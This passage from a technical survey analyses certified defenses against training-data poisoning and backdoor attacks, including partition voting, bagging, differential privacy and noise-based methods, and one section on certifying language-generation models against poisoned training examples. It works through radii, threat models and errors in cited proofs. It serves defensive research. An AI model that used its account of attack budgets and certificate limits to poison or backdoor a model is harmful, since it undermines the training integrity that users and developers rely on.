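| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2 | 125 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 2 | 50 |

For attacks that only flip labels, the full medians of 509, 9 and 20 apply, because the pixel sum does not depend on labels. The best MNIST median is 0.85% of the training data for insertions and 0.42% for modifications. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding shares are 0.018% and 0.008%.

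An attacker who controls more than half of the votes can always win, so a certificate can cover at most half as many insertions or deletions as there are parts, and at most a quarter as many arbitrary modifications. With 50 parts, no prediction can be certified against more than 12 modifications, however robust the base classifiers are.

With 3,000 parts on MNIST, each base classifier learns from only about 20 digits and gets 49.54% of test images right on average. The vote is still accurate because the base classifiers make different mistakes. With 50 parts on GTSRB, the median is 20, close to the ceiling of 25. Doubling the number of parts doubles the ceiling but lowers the median to 4, because the base classifiers' average accuracy falls from 73.94% to 35.64%.

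Better base classifiers can raise the radius without more parts. When Levine and Feizi evened out the lighting in the traffic-sign photographs, the median radius with 50 parts rose from 20 to 23 changes, or from 10 to 11 modifications.

On harder tasks, splitting the training data into even a few parts lowers accuracy sharply. Wang and Feizi used a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 small training images in 1,000 classes. A single network was right 52.53% of the time, while DPA was right 35.92% of the time with three parts and 18.29% with 16. Sixteen parts allow a radius of at most 8, or four modifications, so DPA lost most of the single network's accuracy even though its guarantee could cover only a few edits. Accuracy fell less, from 97.03% for the single network to 83.17% with 16 parts, when the correct class only had to be among 100 guesses.

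Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by estimating how many training points a classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number. This method requires training only a few classifiers on small samples, and it estimates the ceiling before anyone trains the full ensemble.

### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

DPA's certificate uses only the vote totals. Two later methods use more information about the base classifiers to certify larger radii, but both still measure attacks by symmetric difference.

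Wang and colleagues developed Finite Aggregation, which lets the base classifiers' training sets overlap. It divides the data into k·d small buckets and uses each bucket to train d of the k·d base classifiers. As in DPA, which is the special case d = 1, each classifier learns from about 1/k of the data and each point affects 1/k of the votes.

The gain comes from looking at which classifiers share a bucket. Suppose the attacker wants class c′ to beat the winner c. For a classifier that uses a changed bucket, the possible damage to the lead depends on its current vote:

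- 2 if it votes for c,
- 1 if it votes for a third class,
- 0 if it already votes for c′.

Adding this up over the bucket's d classifiers gives the bucket's total damage. A prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the r largest totals add up to at most the lead, or to less than the lead if the rival would win a tie.

If DPA uses 20 parts and the vote is 12–8 for a class that wins ties, the lead is 4 and the radius is 2. Finite Aggregation with d = 5 trains 100 classifiers, and the same proportions give a vote of 60–40 and a lead of 20. If each bucket feeds three classifiers that vote for the winner and two that vote for the rival, it can reduce the lead by 6. Three buckets can reduce the lead by only 18, but four can reduce it by 24, so the radius is 3. In the least favorable arrangement, at least three buckets feed only classifiers that vote for the winner.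 Each of these buckets can reduce the lead by 10, so the radius is 2, as under DPA.

A modification can still affect two buckets, because the old and new versions of the point may have different hashes. In this example, one modification reduces the lead by at most 12 and two reduce it by up to 24, so Finite Aggregation covers one modification. DPA, with a radius of 2, also covers one. Finite Aggregation's extra unit of radius helps against insertions but not modifications, because the radius is halved and rounded down.

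This matters because gains in certified radius are often small. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Finite Aggregation's certificate gave 37.92% of test images a larger radius than DPA's certificate for the same classifiers, by 1.18 on average. An increase of 1 covers another modification only if the old radius was odd. At a symmetric difference of 10, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% under DPA to 50.31% under Finite Aggregation, which required training 32 times as many classifiers.

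*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the voting rule instead. In the first round, each base classifier votes for its favorite class. In the second, each classifier votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. Classifiers whose favorite was eliminated therefore still influence the result, which often widens the winner's lead.

Suppose that four of ten base classifiers vote "car", three "ship" and three "truck", and that "car" wins ties. DPA's radius is zero, because moving one vote from "car" to "ship" changes the outcome. Now suppose that the three classifiers voting "truck" score "car" above "ship", and those voting "ship" score "car" above "truck". In a run-off, "car" beats either of the other classes 7–3, and changing any one vote leaves the prediction the same.

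Two changed votes are enough to change the prediction, however. If one vote moves from "car" to "ship" and another from "car" to "truck", the first round ends 2–4–4 and "car" is eliminated. The certificate has to account for both this route and a defeat in the second round, and it uses whichever requires fewer changes. The radius here is 1, which covers one insertion but no modifications, because a single modification can change both votes.

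Rezaei and colleagues' theorem guarantees the prediction for every symmetric difference strictly below the computed number, whereas Levine and Feizi's includes the number itself. For the 8–2 vote, where a second round between the same two classes would change nothing, the run-off formula gives 4 and DPA's gives 3, so three insertions are safe under both. Halving the 4 would wrongly suggest that two modifications are also safe, when they can turn the vote into 4–6.

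Combining the run-off with Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.31% to 52.55% at a symmetric difference of 10, again with k = 50 and d = 32. Training 32 networks on each of DPA's 50 parts, averaging their scores within each part and then holding a run-off gave a larger gain. At a symmetric difference of 20, this method certified 47.61% of test images, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks. Each part still has one vote, so a modification counts as two changes, and the 47.61% applies to 20 insertions or 10 modifications.

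### Partition defenses from 2026

More recent work applies partition aggregation beyond image classifiers, where the "points" may be sentences, links in a network or whole organizations. Here too, the number of changes an attack counts as depends on which unit is used to assign data to parts.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses the same distance as DPA for language models. Its method splits the training examples into disjoint parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every token (a word or piece of a word). The paper defines an attack's size as the symmetric difference between the original and poisoned training sets, so an edited example counts as two changes, even though the paper's prose describes the limit as a number of modifications.

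Targeted Partition Aggregation also certifies that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful token. Producing a specific token is often harder than just changing the output. Suppose ten models split their votes 5–4–1 among three tokens, and the third is harmful. Moving one vote from the first token to the second is enough to change the output. Making the harmful token win takes three changed votes, for example two from the first token and one from the second, which gives 3–3–4. One edited training example can change at most two votes, so it can change the output but can't make the harmful token win.

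Longer outputs are also harder to certify, because a changed token affects all the predictions after it. A certificate for the tenth token that assumes the first nine are fixed does not cover an attack that changes the third. Ghitu and Wicker therefore developed separate certificates for sequences and phrases.

Gosch and colleagues combine two distances for classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. The attacker can flip node labels and add or remove edges between nodes, but cannot change the nodes' features. The hash uses only those features, so a flipped label stays in its part and can change only one vote. An edge's part depends on the features of the two nodes it connects, so redirecting an edge can move it to another part and change two votes. The combined distance is the number of flipped labels plus the size of the symmetric difference between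 the original and modified sets of edges. A radius of 10 covers ten flips, five redirected edges, or four flips and three redirected edges.

The ceiling can also be restrictive for graphs. Cora-ML, a standard citation network with seven classes, has so few labeled nodes that splitting them into 281 parts would leave about four labels in each, and the ceiling would still be only 140 flips. With 80 parts, plain partitioning was only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single model. Gosch and colleagues therefore generate extra labels and edges within each part before training. Because they do this separately for each part, a flipped label still affects only one vote.

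*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* models an attacker who corrupts rows in a fixed list of examples. Each row stays in one part, so corrupting r rows changes at most r parts. A modification therefore changes at most one vote.

In federated learning, many clients train a model together while keeping their own data. *CARVY-FL* (2026) places each client in exactly one group, trains a model for each group and combines their predictions by voting. Its certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy when at most m clients are malicious. A malicious client can change at most one vote, even if it rewrites all of its data, because its group doesn't depend on the data. The number of altered records therefore doesn't matter, but an attacker who controls clients in several groups can change several votes by altering one record in each client.

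## What do bagging and differential privacy charge for each kind of change?

Partition aggregation assigns every training point to a fixed part, so a proof can count the votes that each change affects. Bagging and differentially private training rely on randomness instead, so their proofs measure a change by how much it shifts the probability of each prediction. Under bagging, one modification can count for almost the same as one insertion or almost twice as much, depending on how lopsided the vote is.

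### How the bagging certificate works

Jia and colleagues analyze a version of bagging in which each base classifier trains on k points drawn at random, with replacement, from the n training points. Here k is the size of a subsample, not the number of parts. The label probability of a class is the chance that a classifier trained this way predicts that class for the test input. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest label probability. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winning class's label probability, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Δ = p₁ − p₂.

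Think of a subsample as an ordered list of k points. The original dataset has nᵏ such lists, all equally likely. If an attacker removes d points and adds i points, every list that contains a removed point disappears, and new lists that contain added points become possible. As shares of the original nᵏ lists,

lost = 1 − (1 − d/n)ᵏ

gained = (1 + (i − d)/n)ᵏ − (1 − d/n)ᵏ.

At worst, every lost list produced a vote for the winner and every gained list produces a vote for the runner-up. The prediction therefore stands if

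lost + gained < Δ.

This is the central inequality of Jia and colleagues' proof, written in terms of i and d, with two rounding terms of less than 1/nᵏ each omitted. Their certified radius is the largest r for which the inequality holds for every dataset whose edit count is at most r.

### 305 modifications, 353 insertions or 957 deletions

An attack that only modifies points has i = d = r, so it loses and gains equally many lists. An attack that only deletes points gains none, and one that only inserts points loses none. Solving the inequality for r in each case gives Jia and colleagues' three corollaries:

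- modifications only: r < n·(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k))
- deletions only: r < n·(1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/k))
- insertions only: r < n·((1 + Δ)^(1/k) − 1)

Take n = 60,000, the size of MNIST, with subsamples of k = 100 images and a gap of 0.8, for example because p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then

- modifications: 60,000 × (1 − 0.6^0.01) = 60,000 × 0.0050952 = 305.7, so the radius is 305
- deletions: 60,000 × (1 − 0.2^0.01) = 60,000 × 0.0159656 = 957.9, so the radius is 957
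- insertions: 60,000 × (1.8^0.01 − 1) = 60,000 × 0.0058952 = 353.7, so the radius is 353

The attacks use up the gap of 80% in different ways:

| Attack | Lists lost | Lists gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305 modifications | 39.93% | 39.93% | 79.86% |
| 353 insertions | 0% | 79.79% | 79.79% |
| 957 deletions | 79.97% | 0% | 79.97% |
| 330 insertions and 100 deletions | 15.36% | 61.97% | 77.34% |

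Deletions are the weakest attack because they leave no poison in the data for a subsample to draw. They also have diminishing returns, since many of the lists that contain the 900th deleted point have already disappeared with an earlier one. Insertions have increasing returns, because new points form lists with each other as well as with the old ones. On the other hand, they enlarge the dataset, so the original lists all survive and keep their votes. (If the votes come from data that is already poisoned, undoing an insertion means deleting a point, and the two corollaries trade places.)

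A modification therefore costs about 353/305 ≈ 1.16 times as much as an insertion here, not twice as much as under partition aggregation with a content hash. But 1.16 is not a constant of bagging. With the same n and k, the radii for other gaps are:

| Gap | Modifications | Insertions | Deletions | Insertions per modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 57 | 63 | 1.90 |
| 0.50 | 172 | 243 | 414 | 1.41 |
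| 0.80 | 305 | 353 | 957 | 1.16 |
| 0.98 | 402 | 411 | 2,301 | 1.02 |

When the gap is small, the prediction could change after only a few lists do, and a modification counts for about as much as a deletion plus an insertion. The ratio falls toward 1 as the vote approaches unanimity, so a factor of two would be least accurate for the predictions that bagging certifies most strongly.

### Why the general radius is the modification figure

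The certificate has to cover any mix of changes within edit count r. Jia and colleagues prove that the most damaging mix is r modifications whenever r is at most n·(1 − 2^(−1/(k−1))), which is 418 in the example. This condition always holds for radii that can be certified. Even a gap of 1, the largest possible, supports only 414 modifications, because beyond that more than half of all subsamples contain a changed point. The general radius is therefore 305. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the curve for attackers who can make any mix of changes coincides with the curve for attackers who only modify.

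The same inequality also gives a radius in symmetric difference. For a fixed total i + d, replacing an insertion with a deletion always lowers the sum of lost and gained lists, so the worst case consists entirely of insertions. The symmetric-difference radius is therefore 353, whereas converting the edit-count radius by the general rule would give only 305. The proof also covers some attacks outside both radii. For example, the attack in the last row of the first table, with 330 insertions and 100 deletions, passes the test although it has an edit count of 330 and a symmetric difference of 430. A defender can check a particular attack by putting its i and d into the inequality.

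Rose and Oprea recover Jia and colleagues' certificate exactly, but only for attackers who replace points. In the example, their method would also give 305, but as a number of replacements.

### Tight against an unknown learner

Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about how the base classifiers learn. For any r above the certified radius, they construct a poisoned dataset and a learning algorithm that satisfies the bounds p₁ and p₂ on the original data but makes the prediction change or end in a tie on the poisoned data. The theorem sets the rounding terms to zero. It also requires p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 and p₁ + (c − 1)·p₂ ≥ 1, where c is the number of classes, so that p₁ and p₂ can both occur in an actual set of class probabilities.

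The constructed algorithm is artificial, because it votes for the winner on every list that the attacker destroys and for the runner-up on every list that the attacker creates. After 306 modifications, the winner would have 49.97% of the votes. Nothing suggests that a neural network would behave like this. Of the subsamples that 305 modifications affect, about 77% contain only one changed image among 100, but the proof counts all of their votes for the attacker.

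The subsample size, k, limits the certified radius. Larger subsamples make better classifiers but are more likely to contain a changed point. With k = 30, Jia and colleagues' default for MNIST, no prediction can have a certified radius above 1,370. On CIFAR-10 they use k = 500 because the task is harder, which lowers the limit to 69. With k = 100, bagging classified 91.1% of MNIST test images correctly and certified those predictions against any 100 changes.

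### The confidence level

More than 10⁴⁷⁷ lists of 100 images can be drawn from MNIST, so nobody can compute the label probabilities exactly. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 classifiers on random subsamples, count their votes and derive p₁ and p₂ from a standard confidence interval for proportions. If the intervals don't separate the top two classes, the method abstains.

An unlucky draw of subsamples can make the interval wrong and the radius too large. Jia and colleagues keep the probability that any certificate is wrong to at most 0.001 by dividing that allowance among all 10,000 test images. This risk doesn't depend on the attacker, and partition aggregation avoids it by counting every vote instead of estimating from a sample.

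The caution weakens the guarantee only slightly. If all 1,000 classifiers agree, the lower bound on p₁ is only 98.17%, which gives a gap of about 96.35%. With k = 100, that gap supports 393 changes instead of 414.

### Bagging with a fixed set of classifiers

Chen and colleagues certify the vote of the classifiers that the defender actually trained, so they need no confidence level. Their attacker has separate budgets for insertions, deletions and modifications. For hash bagging, however, the certificate depends only on the sum of these budgets, with modifications counted twice, so it measures the symmetric difference.

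For ordinary bagging, Chen and colleagues certify only modifications. Their program looks for the records whose modification would overturn the most predictions, given which subsamples contain each record. This method doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because either one changes the list from which the subsamples are drawn and could alter many of them at once.

Once the classifiers are fixed, the certificate also has to account for the records that appear in the most subsamples, rather than the average record. In one experiment, 20 classifiers each train on 5% of 35,211 bank records. A record is in one subsample on average, but by chance about ten records should be in six subsamples and perhaps one in seven. Two well-chosen records can therefore affect more than half of the votes. The individual certificates for ordinary bagging cover 3,917 of 10,000 predictions with a budget of 1 and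 none with a budget of 2.

Hash bagging, which limits how many subsamples any record can reach, still covers 9,009 predictions at a budget of 2. The table that reports these figures defines the budget for both methods as the weighted sum above. Under that definition a modification counts as 2, so a budget of 1 would allow none. For ordinary bagging, a budget of 1 must therefore mean one modification. The like-for-like comparison is between ordinary bagging at a budget of 1, which covers 3,917 predictions, and hash bagging at a budget of 2, which still covers more than twice as many.

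### Neighboring datasets and group privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people in a dataset. It requires that changing one record barely change the distribution of an algorithm's output, which also limits what a poisoner can achieve with one record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs. Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy.

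In differential privacy, how much each kind of change counts depends on which datasets are defined as neighbors. Under the add-or-remove relation, two datasets are neighbors if one is the other plus one record. Under the replace-one relation, they are neighbors if they have the same size and differ in one record.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to larger changes by moving from neighbor to neighbor. If δ is zero, r steps multiply any probability by at most e^(rε) and at least e^(−rε). (If δ isn't zero, it grows too, to δ·(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).) Suppose M trains a classifier and outputs its prediction for one test input, and the defender predicts the most probable label. That label stays the same if

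e^(−rε)·p₁ > e^(rε)·p₂, or r < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10.99, so the guarantee lasts for ten steps. What ten steps cover depends on the relation:

| Neighbors differ by | Insertions or deletions covered | Modifications covered |
|---|---|---|
| One added or removed record | 10 | 5 |
| One replaced record | 0 | 10 |

The add-or-remove relation thus gives a radius measured in symmetric difference, and the replace-one relation gives one measured in replacements. An algorithm that satisfies the add-or-remove definition with a given ε also satisfies the replace-one definition with 2ε, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. A replace-one guarantee does not imply an add-or-remove guarantee. For example, an algorithm that publishes only the exact number of training records satisfies the replace-one definition with ε = 0 but does not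 satisfy the add-or-remove definition for any finite ε.

For some algorithms, ε is the same whether one record is added or replaced. For example, if an algorithm publishes only the number of spam emails, plus noise, adding or replacing one email changes the true count by at most one. For a sum of vectors of limited length, a replacement can move the sum twice as far as an addition, because it can remove one vector and add another that points the opposite way. The same is true of private training of neural networks.

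### From average accuracy to single predictions

Ma, Zhu and Hsu were the first to turn this property into a certified defense, in 2019. According to Jia and colleagues, the 2019 theorem bounds the expected test accuracy of a privately trained classifier after an attacker poisons r records, but it doesn't guarantee any particular prediction.

This kind of bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. Expected error is an average of probabilities, so with δ = 0 each step multiplies it by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.3 and the expected error without an attack is 1%, the bound on the error is 4.5% after five steps and 90% after 15. Jia and colleagues used ε = 0.3 when they compared the method with bagging on MNIST-1-7. At 50 poisoned images, the private classifier had a certified accuracy of zero, while bagging with subsamples of 50 images had 96.95%. Jia and colleagues describe Ma, Zhu and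 Hsu's guarantee as covering modifications, deletions and insertions, but they don't give the neighbor relation, which determines whether a modification counts as one step or two.

*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to single predictions. The researchers train up to 1,000 models with noise and use either the share of models that predict each label or the average score they give it. They then compute a radius for each test input, using a test like the one above but with tighter formulas. Their confidence level applies to each input separately, so with an error probability of 0.1% per input, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Jia and colleagues instead allow a 0.1% chance that one or more of the certificates are wrong.

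Liu and colleagues define both neighbors and the radius by the symmetric difference, so a radius of 10 covers five modifications. But they list modifications among the attacker's possible changes and describe the symmetric difference as the smallest number of operations that turns one dataset into the other. Since replacing a point is a single operation, a reader could easily mistake the radius for a count of edits and think the defense covers ten modifications.

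### An error in the group-privacy step

The models are trained with DP-SGD, a private form of the usual step-by-step method for training neural networks. Each step draws a random minibatch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, which describes how to change the model to fit that example better. DP-SGD shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up all the gradients and adds random noise to the sum. If the maximum length is 1, one example can move the sum by at most 1.

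Liu and colleagues' improved theorem on group privacy treats r changed examples as one example that is more likely to be drawn. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, found a mistake in this step. The theorem still assumes that the sum moves by at most 1, but a minibatch containing several of the r examples can move it by up to r. The radii that Liu and colleagues derived from the theorem therefore lack a valid proof.

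Saxena and colleagues' correction replaces the noise level σ with σ/r. This is safe but pessimistic, because it treats a minibatch with one changed example as if it contained all the changed examples. With an average minibatch of 128 out of 60,000 images and 30 changed images, about 6% of minibatches contain at least one changed image and only about 0.2% contain two or more.

Their own method avoids the waste by considering how many changed examples each minibatch contains. Its threat model allows up to R additions or removals, and the method checks all R + 1 ways to split R into r₊ additions and r₋ removals. If each example enters a minibatch with probability γ, the removed examples shift the expected sum by up to γ·r₋ in one direction, and the added ones shift it by up to γ·r₊ in the other. The certificate is tight for an attacker who could choose the gradients freely.

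An approximation shows what this means for modifications. When σ/γ is large, as in these experiments, Saxena and colleagues find that a training step behaves almost like adding noise of size σ/γ to a plain sum. After T steps, the total shift in units of noise is about

(r₊ + r₋)·γ·√T/σ.

One of their MNIST settings has σ = 3, γ = 128/60,000 and eight passes through the data, or 3,750 steps, so each addition or removal contributes about 0.0435. A prediction with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 tolerates a total shift of 1.28, so it survives about 29 additions or removals. It survives only 14 modifications, because each one contributes to both r₊ and r₋. In this approximation, unlike in bagging, the factor of two applies whatever the gap. Longer training also reduces the radius, because the changed examples can affect more steps. Doubling the number of steps divides the radius by about 1.4.

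### A substitution that counts as one change

Saxena and colleagues also apply their framework to partition aggregation, and here the relation slips. They want to combine it with noise on the test input, so that one certificate covers attackers who alter both the training data and the input. Their theorem considers N parts and up to R changes to the dataset, each of which may be a deletion, an insertion or a substitution. If δ_b(ε) is the smallest δ for which the noise on the test input is private at a given ε, the theorem gives the combined procedure

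δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε).

The term R/N is the share of parts the attacker can change. The proof assumes that R changes to the data alter at most R parts, but when a content hash assigns data to parts, one substitution can alter two. With 100 parts and ten substitutions, the formula gives a share of 10%, but the attacker may be able to change 20% of the parts.

The experiments that use the partition aggregation theorem count insertions and deletions, so the mistake doesn't affect them. The theorem becomes correct if R is the number of altered parts, or if each substitution counts as two changes. Another theorem in the same paper, about small edits to training examples, correctly treats K substitutions as K insertions plus K deletions.

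## What is left out when a certificate allows only changes in place?

Some certificates assume an attacker who can only modify points, which avoids the question of how much a modification should count. The dataset keeps its size, and each altered point stays in its place with new features, a new label or both. These certificates limit both how many points change and how far each one may move. A tight limit on distance can greatly increase the number of changed points a defense withstands. One defense described below withstands one-pixel changes to over a thousand MNIST images for some test inputs, but arbitrary changes to only a few hundred. However, the guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions, and often doesn't cover large modifications either.

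### One length for the whole training set

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defends against backdoor attacks that add a faint pattern to some of the training images. It treats the training set as one long list of numbers, containing every feature of every point. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number and trains a classifier on the noisy copy. It does this 1,000 times for MNIST, with fresh noise each time, and the classifiers then vote.

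If the attacker changes the features of point i by δᵢ, the whole list shifts by a Euclidean length of

L = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²).

The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only this length matters. Let p₁ and p₂ again be the bounds on the winner's and the runner-up's shares of the vote, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a shift of length L, the winner still has at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − L/σ) and the runner-up at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + L/σ). The winner therefore stays ahead if

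L < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This single budget combines the number of points with the distance. If m points each move by ε, then L = √m·ε, so doubling the distance divides the number of points by four. With σ = 0.5, the value Weber and colleagues use for MNIST, and with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit on L is about 0.641:

| Distance each image moves | Images covered |
|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 60,000 |
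| 0.05 | 164 |
| 0.1 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so inverting one pixel from black to white moves an image by 1, and turning an all-black digit image all white moves it by 28. The certificate in the table covers 41 images with a pattern of length 0.1, the strength that Weber and colleagues test, but it does not cover even one image with an inverted pixel. If all 1,000 classifiers agree, the limit is still only about 1.23, enough for one such image.

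The experiments were also small. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 60 images, 0.1% of the MNIST training data. With a one-pixel pattern, they certified 23.5% of the triggered test images that had fooled an undefended network. In the 2023 conference version of *RAB*, they acknowledge the practical limitation that the defender can't certify anything without upper bounds on both the strength of the pattern and the number of poisoned points.

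The budget does not cover label changes. A backdoor attack usually adds a pattern to the poisoned images and changes their labels, and Weber and colleagues include both steps in their definition of an attack. But their guarantee compares the poisoned dataset with one that lacks the patterns and keeps the attacker's labels, so it proves only that the patterns made no difference. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping can still succeed, and certificates for labels alone need a different kind of noise.

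### Counting altered features

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) sets separate budgets for points and features. The attacker may alter up to r training points and up to s features in each, and a change to a feature counts the same whatever its size. In another version the attacker may also change labels. The text describes this as changing up to s features "and the label", but the formula counts a label change toward s, so with s = 1 the attacker can change one feature or the label, but not both.

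The defense combines bagging with noise. In each subsample, every feature keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise switches to a different value chosen at random. Bagging makes it unlikely that a base classifier is trained on many altered points. The noise helps against the altered points that are sampled, because it can turn an altered point and its original into the same noisy point.

The noise helps more when the two noisy versions overlap more. For black-and-white pixels with ρ = 0.8, the overlap is 40% if the attacker changed one pixel but only 7% if the attacker changed eight, because the noise is unlikely to hide that many changes at once. Zhang and colleagues' results on MNIST follow this pattern. With ρ = 0.8 and subsamples of 100 images, the certified accuracy for a limit of eight pixels (about 1% of the 784 in an image) was almost the same as for no limit. For limits of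 eight pixels or more, plain bagging did better.

The table gives certified accuracy in the two extreme cases, where the attacker may alter one pixel per image or all of them:

| One pixel per image: images altered | Certified accuracy | Any pixels: images altered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.72% | 0 | 90.72% |
| 0.5% | 73.94% | 0.27% | 74.50% |
| 1.0% | 46.20% | 0.53% | 39.21% |
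| 2.0% | 24.23% | 0.83% | 0% |

When about 0.5% of the training images (300) are altered, removing the limit of one altered pixel per image reduces certified accuracy from 73.94% to somewhere in the forties. The measured figure at 0.53% is 39.21%, and a straight line between the measured values gives about 44% at 0.5%. With the limit, nearly the same certified accuracy holds for almost twice as many altered images. The limit also raises bagging's ceiling, which is 414 arbitrary modifications for subsamples of 100. With one altered pixel per image, almost a quarter of test images are certified against 1,200 modifications.

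On EMBER, a malware detection dataset, with ρ = 0.95 and 0.2% of the training points altered, certified accuracy was 57.36% when the attacker could change one feature per point and 30.36% when the attacker could change any number of features.

A limit on the number of changed features and a limit on Euclidean distance do not convert well into each other. If features range from 0 to 1, changing s of them moves a point by at most √s, so a certificate for distance √s covers every such change. But a tiny move can change every feature, so a certificate for s features does not cover any Euclidean distance limit, however small, unless s is the total number of features.

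### A region instead of a radius

Rose and Oprea extend this approach to many kinds of noise and distance. They describe their attacker with four numbers:

- m, the number of training points that may change
- ε_f, the distance that the features of each altered point may move
- ε_l, the same for its label
- ε_te, the distance that the features of the test input may move.

They call this attacker, who can't insert or delete points, a replacement adversary, and their proof relies on the dataset's size staying fixed. The proof pairs every possible subsample of the clean data with the subsample of the poisoned data that contains the same positions, and bounds how much the two can differ. If the attacker could insert a point, some subsamples of the poisoned data would have no counterpart in the clean data, and the rest would have a different probability from their counterparts.

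For Gaussian noise, the calculation combines bagging's binomial probabilities with the square root from RAB. A subsample of k points contains s altered ones with probability P(s), the binomial probability for k draws that each hit an altered point with chance m/n. Its features have then moved by at most √s·ε_f in total. The largest change in any label's probability is

τ = Σ P(s)·(2Φ(√s·ε_f/(2σ)) − 1),

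where the sum runs over s from 0 to k. The term in brackets is the part of the two noisy versions that doesn't overlap. In the simplest form of the test, the prediction stands if 2τ < p₁ − p₂. Without a limit on distance, the bracket equals 1 for every s above zero, and the test becomes Jia and colleagues' formula for modifications.

Take Rose and Oprea's settings for MNIST, k = 100 and σ = 0.5, with the same vote as before, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1:

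| Limit on distance (ε_f) | Overlap for one altered image | Images covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 462 |
| 2 | 5% | 320 |
| None | 0% | 305 |

This explains why, in Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST, a limit of 1 gave a substantially larger certified radius than plain bagging, but a limit of 2 gave almost no advantage. A distance of 2 is small for an image, since inverting four pixels is enough to reach it. Doubling σ would restore the overlap, but the noisier images would make the base classifiers less accurate. Rose and Oprea conclude that bagging alone, with no noise added to the features, is better against large changes.

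Because the four numbers affect one another, Rose and Oprea report a robustness region, the set of all combinations for which the prediction provably stays the same. In the example, the region includes moving 462 images by at most 1 each with their labels unchanged, and giving 305 images any new features and labels. Neither guarantee implies the other, so a report should include both. The 462 doesn't apply to attacks that change labels, because the example adds no noise to labels. Any classifier that trains on an image with a flipped label therefore uses that label, regardless of the noise on the features.

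When an attacker also changes the test input, every base classifier receives the altered input, even though bagging leaves many subsamples without an altered training point. In the formula, s·ε_f² becomes s·ε_f² + ε_te² under the square root, which is above zero even when s is zero. For backdoor attacks on MNIST, Rose and Oprea therefore used stronger noise, with σ = 0.75 or 1.

They also compared their method with RAB on MNIST-1-7, for an attacker who can move training images and the test image by 1 each. With 2% of the training images altered, their certified accuracy was still above 45%, while RAB's was trivial beyond 0.5%. RAB trains every classifier on all the data, so at 2% about 260 altered images contribute to the shift, which is √260 ≈ 16. A subsample of 100 images contains two altered ones on average, so the shift is about √2 ≈ 1.4. Zhang and colleagues report a similar gap in telling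 handwritten 0s from 1s. With 1.5% of the images altered by one pixel each, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images and RAB none.

The comparison requires converting the attacker's budget into RAB's terms, as √m·ε_f. The reverse conversion isn't exact, because RAB doesn't separately limit how many points change. An attacker with RAB's budget can change every image slightly and a few of them more.

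### Free replacement in a fixed order

Certificates of this type don't have to limit how far a point can move. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* defines two attackers. The bounded attacker may alter up to a given number of points, changing each feature and label by at most a set amount. The other may replace up to the same number of points with any points from a permitted domain, which can be the whole input space.

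The method expresses the entire training run as one optimization problem, with the altered data, every gradient step and the final predictions as variables. A solver then searches for the permitted dataset that does the most damage. If the solver finishes, the attack it has found is provably the worst, but even if it runs out of time, it still provides a valid bound on the damage. In the classification experiments, damage means the number of errors on a whole test set after a single attack, so the attacker has one budget for all test inputs rather than a new one for each.

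Exact answers take a lot of computation, and all the experiments used a single linear layer. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped five or fewer labels. In the largest free-replacement attack described, the attacker could replace eight of 80 flowers from the Iris dataset.

Both attackers must also keep the training points in the same order. A replacement point takes the original's position in the same minibatch, and the random seed that sets the order and the initial parameters stays the same. The guarantee therefore applies to one particular training run.

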